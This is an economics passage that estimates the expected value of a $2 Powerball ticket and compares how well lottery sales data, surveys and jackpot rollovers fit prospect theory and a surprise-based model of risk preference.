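### What a $2 ticket pays

The games also differ widely in ways the average doesn't show. A ticket for Powerball, one of the two big multi-state jackpot games, cost $2 under the rules in force in February 2020. Lockwood and colleagues list the game's prizes and odds.

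| Prize | Odds | EV |
|---|---|---|
| Jackpot, on average $101 million in cash | 1 in 292,201,338 | $0.31 |
| $1 million | 1 in 11,688,054 | $0.086 |
| $50,000 | 1 in 913,129 | $0.055 |
| $100 (two ways to win) | 1 in 36,525 and 1 in 14,494 | $0.010 |
| $7 (two ways to win) | 1 in 580 and 1 in 701 | $0.022 |
| $4 (two ways to win) | 1 in 92 and 1 in 38 | $0.15 |

The EV depends heavily on how one counts the jackpot. The advertised figure is the sum of 30 annual payments, and the cash value is only about 59% of it. Winners split the jackpot if several tickets match, which lowers the average prize by about 9%. They also owe income tax, which Lockwood and colleagues assume is 30% for all prizes. The next table applies these corrections one after another.

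| Jackpot counted as | EV of the ticket | EV per dollar spent | Price/EV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised sum, about $171 million | $0.91 | $0.45 | 2.2 |
| Cash value | $0.67 | $0.33 | 3.0 |
| Cash value, allowing for shared jackpots | $0.63 | $0.32 | 3.2 |
| The same, after 30% tax on all prizes | $0.44 | $0.22 | 4.5 |

A Powerball buyer who cared only about the money would therefore need a CE/EV ratio of at least 3.2 before tax, or 4.5 after tax. Mega Millions paid back less, at 28 cents per dollar before tax.

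Instant or "scratch-off" tickets are a better deal because they return a larger share to winners, as Lockwood and colleagues note. They made up 65% of sales in 2019, against 9% for the two jackpot games. If the jackpot games returned about 30% and the remaining games returned no more than instant tickets did, instant tickets must have returned at least 63% for the overall average to reach 60%. Their price is then at most 1.6 times their EV before tax. A premium of 40% would be enough only if instant tickets returned at least 71%.

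Very large jackpots might seem to turn Powerball into a good bet, but they also attract buyers, who then share the prize. Compiani, Magnolfi and Smith (2024), in *An Equilibrium Model of Rollover Lotteries*, give a formula for this. If Q people hold tickets with randomly chosen numbers, the odds are one in N and the final jackpot is J, the jackpot adds

J × (1 − e^(−Q/N))/Q

to the EV of each ticket. The fraction 1 − e^(−Q/N) is the chance that anybody wins. Suppose the cash jackpot is $900 million and players buy 600 million tickets. A sole winner's prize would have an EV of $3.08, but the formula gives only $1.31. With the smaller prizes, the ticket is worth $1.63 before tax and $1.14 after it, still less than its $2 price.

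### What a purchase reveals

The $2 price of a ticket is a lower bound on what it is worth to a buyer, which could be $2.10 or $50. The price is an upper bound for people who don't buy, and over 40% of the Americans whom Lockwood and colleagues surveyed reported spending nothing on lotteries. Payout rates alone therefore can't identify a typical CE/EV ratio, even if players care only about money.

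Players also pay for the enjoyment of playing. Compiani and colleagues assume that people buy a ticket when the thrill of playing is worth more to them than the expected loss. On the average Powerball ticket, that loss is $1.37 before tax. Someone for whom the thrill is worth $1.40 would buy the ticket even with a CE/EV ratio of exactly 1. Many people may also not bother to work out the loss because the sums are small. Respondents in the survey reported spending about $15 a month on average, and the top tenth of spenders accounted for 56% of the total.

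People also buy lottery tickets because they misjudge the odds. Guryan and Kearney (2008), in *Gambling at Lucky Stores*, found that a shop's sales rose by 12% to 38%, relative to other shops, in the week after it sold a winning Texas Lotto ticket with a large prize. Some of the increase lasted for up to 40 weeks, although a shop's past luck has no effect on its customers' chances. Players who believe in lucky shops may be using the wrong probabilities. If so, a model that uses the true odds would give too high an estimate of their taste for risk.

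Errors don't all affect spending in the same direction, however. Lockwood and colleagues' average respondent believed that lotteries return only 29% of sales as prizes, less than half the true share, and this belief should discourage people from playing. The researchers predict that Americans would spend 43% less if they made none of several kinds of error, based on the statistical relationship between those errors and spending. They warn that the estimate isn't causal, since people who make such errors may differ in other ways.

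Lockwood and colleagues took a more direct approach, asking people for the maximum they would pay. Their small online survey of 200 respondents described a Mega Millions draw with a cash jackpot of $153.9 million. The median respondent would have paid $4 and the mean was $6.11, after the researchers dropped 20 people who named $50 or more. With the same allowance for sharing, the ticket's EV was about $0.71 before tax, so the median answer is 5.6 times the EV. Nobody had to pay, and the answers include any enjoyment of the game, so the ratio for the money alone could be a good deal lower, but it would have to be very much lower to fit a premium of 30% or 40%.

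The respondents had no general liking for risk. When they chose between $110 for certain and an even chance of $200, or between $210 for certain and an even chance of $400, only 12% of answers favored the gamble. When the amounts were in millions of dollars, 2% did. A model of their choices has to combine a strong preference for a small chance of a jackpot with an aversion to even-chance gambles that grows with the stakes.

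### Rollovers as a natural experiment

If nobody wins the jackpot, the money rolls over to the next draw. The jackpot can grow tenfold or more within weeks while the odds and the ticket price stay the same, which is close to an ideal experiment on the effect of stakes. But most of the smaller prizes don't grow with the jackpot, so a rollover raises the largest outcome of the gamble rather than scaling all of them.

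Lockwood and colleagues studied 2,035 draws of Powerball and Mega Millions between June 2010 and February 2020. Strong sales also make the jackpot bigger, so simply comparing sales with jackpots would be misleading. But for a given number of tickets sold, whether anyone won the last jackpot was a matter of chance. The researchers used that outcome to predict the next jackpot, then measured how sales responded to the part of the jackpot it predicted.

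An extra 10 cents of expected value from the jackpot, which for Powerball takes about $32 million more in cash, raised national sales by about 19%. The estimate of the price effect comes from the two occasions when a game went from $1 to $2 a ticket. People bought about 40% fewer tickets after the increase, adjusting for the larger jackpots that came with it.

California provides a test for smaller prizes. A court ruling there bars games in which players bet against the house, so the second prize also depends on sales and rolls over. An extra ten cents of EV in the second prize raised Californian sales by less than 1%, an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the 95% interval rules out an effect of more than about 2%. Players may not know how large the second prize is. Billboards advertise the jackpot, but players have to estimate the second prize from the results of the last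 draw. The work appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, and the final abstract by Lockwood and colleagues likewise reports that sales respond more to the jackpot's EV than to price and not at all to the second prize.

Ticket sales depend on whether the CE exceeds a fixed price, not on the CE/EV ratio, so rising sales don't show that people become more risk seeking as the jackpot grows. Suppose a $2 ticket has an EV of 40 cents and somebody values it at four times that, or $1.60, so they don't buy it. After several rollovers, the EV is 80 cents and the ratio has fallen to three, which is the peanuts effect, but they now value the ticket at $2.40 and buy it.

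Compiani and colleagues explain rollover sales without any change in the ratio. In their model, buyers are risk neutral, so a larger jackpot only reduces the expected loss they accept for the thrill of playing. Using 204 draws from 2013 to 2015, the researchers estimate that a 1% fall in the expected loss raises sales by 1.70% for Mega Millions and 1.55% for Powerball. The model also predicted average revenue reasonably well for the next two years, after Powerball had lengthened its odds.

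Earlier economists had likewise treated a rollover as a price cut. *The Effect of New Jersey Lottery Promotions on Consumer Demand* cites an estimate for the British lottery in which a 1% rise in the effective price lowers sales by 1.03% in the long run, and estimates of about 0.65% for lotteries in Canada and Israel. These figures measure how sensitive buyers are to the effective price, but they can't show whether buyers are risk neutral, because the method assumes that buyers value a dollar of the jackpot's expected value the same as a dollar off the price.

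Lockwood and colleagues' results contradict that assumption. In their logarithmic units, the coefficient is 1.73 for an extra $1 of jackpot EV and −0.515 for an extra $1 on the price. The ratio of their sizes implies that buyers respond to an extra $1 of jackpot EV as they would to a price cut of about $3.35. Compiani and colleagues couldn't have detected this, because neither game changed its price during their estimation period.

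The figure of $3.35 allows a rough guess at how the CE/EV ratio changes. A person who is only just willing to pay $2 for an EV of $0.63 has a ratio of 3.2. An extra dollar of EV adds $3.35 of value, which is nearly the same rate, so the ratio would hardly change as the jackpot grew. But if $1 of the $2 pays for enjoyment that doesn't depend on the prize, the ratio for the money alone is 1.6, and a larger jackpot raises it. If news coverage of huge jackpots brings in extra buyers, $3.35 is too high and the ratio could be falling. Rollovers therefore can't show even the direction of the magnitude effect without separate measures of enjoyment and publicity.

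Comparisons between states are even less informative, because stakes and probability change together. In *The Peculiar Scale Economies of Lotto* (1991; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1993), Cook and Clotfelter found that people in more populous states spend more per head on lotto, a game with long odds and a shared jackpot. These states offer bigger jackpots, but at longer odds. Cook and Clotfelter suggest that players judge their chances by how often anybody wins. If so, a populous state can lengthen the odds without making a win seem less likely.

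### Seven valuations of one ticket

The calculations below apply each model to the Powerball ticket. They use the average jackpot, reduce it for sharing and take 30% tax off every prize, which leaves a jackpot of $64 million and an EV of $0.44. They count the prizes as gains and compare each model's CE with the $2 price. Both versions of prospect theory use Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function, applied by rank as in their 1992 theory, and the power function has an exponent of 0.88. The surprise model has its usual parameters, with money in dollars. Partial rescaling divides every prize by the top prize raised to the power 0.625.

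| Model | Value of the ticket | Value if the jackpot doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $0.44 | $0.66 |
| Prospect theory, power function | $104 | $192 |
| Prospect theory, logarithm with c = 0.001 | $1.65 | $1.65 |
| Prospect theory, logarithm with c = 0.00001 | $19.79 | $20.26 |
| Surprise model, unscaled | $9,700 | $43,000 |
| Surprise model, partly rescaled | $0.44 | $0.66 |
| Surprise model, fully rescaled | $0.44 | $0.66 |

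Doubling the average jackpot adds about 31 cents to a ticket's expected value before tax. The sales data imply that buyers value each extra dollar of expected value at $3.35, so doubling the jackpot makes the ticket worth roughly $1 more to them.

The power function predicts a purchase, but it values the ticket at $104, which implies absurd spending. This overvaluation comes mostly from the decision weights. The weighting function gives the jackpot a weight about 2,000 times its probability, although Tversky and Kahneman's experiment included no chance below 1%. Lockwood and colleagues estimate from sales data that the jackpot's weight is 221 times its probability, and that smaller prizes get only about a third of the weight their odds would justify. Putting those weights into the power function lowers the ticket's value to about $7. However, the weights depend on the researchers' assumption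 of logarithmic utility of wealth, and a calculation in their appendix gives 311 instead of 221.

With c at 0.001 per dollar, the logarithmic model values the $2 ticket at $1.65, so a little enjoyment from playing would be enough to explain a purchase. But the model comes close for the wrong reason, because the jackpot contributes less than 8 cents of that value. Doubling the jackpot adds only half a cent, since the utility curve is almost flat at such sums. An extra dollar of after-tax expected value adds 72 cents to the ticket's value if it goes into the second prize but only 3 cents if it goes into the jackpot, whereas buyers respond more to the jackpot. Lowering c to 0.00001 increases the effect of doubling the jackpot to 47 cents, but it also raises the ticket's value to almost $20.

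Lockwood and colleagues had the same problem with three standard weighting functions, including Tversky and Kahneman's. None could match the responses to both prizes with believable parameters. They instead used a function that jumps as soon as the probability is above zero and then rises linearly. The jump gives the jackpot a weight that barely depends on its odds. Combined with their utility function, this weighting function implies that the average purchased ticket is worth $3.35 to its buyer, coincidentally the same as the price cut above.

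The unscaled surprise model predicts that people would pay $9,700 for a $2 ticket, because its exponent of 1.6 turns a surprise of $64 million into a multiplier of nearly 22,000 for the EV. Full rescaling removes this multiplier, and the ticket's predicted value falls to within a millionth of a cent of its EV. With partial rescaling, the predicted value is only about a hundredth of a cent higher. Neither rescaled version predicts a purchase unless the buyer gets about $1.56 of enjoyment from playing.

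Tuning the partly rescaled model doesn't help. To make the ticket worth $2, k₁ would have to rise from 2 to about 20,700, and the person would then pay $2,600 for a one-in-100 chance of $100. Lowering the power from 0.625 to about 0.30, which shrinks the outcomes less, would also make the Powerball ticket worth $2. A one-in-100 chance of $100 would then be worth a tolerable $3.70, but a coin toss for $100 would be worth less than 50 cents.

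Ticket purchases can't rule out the fully rescaled model, because it can explain any purchase if the buyer enjoys playing enough. The model has more trouble explaining how sales respond to jackpots and prices. In it, $1 of extra expected value from the jackpot is worth 70 cents after tax, about a fifth of the $3.35 that sales imply. Publicity, or a thrill that grows with the jackpot, would have to account for the rest.
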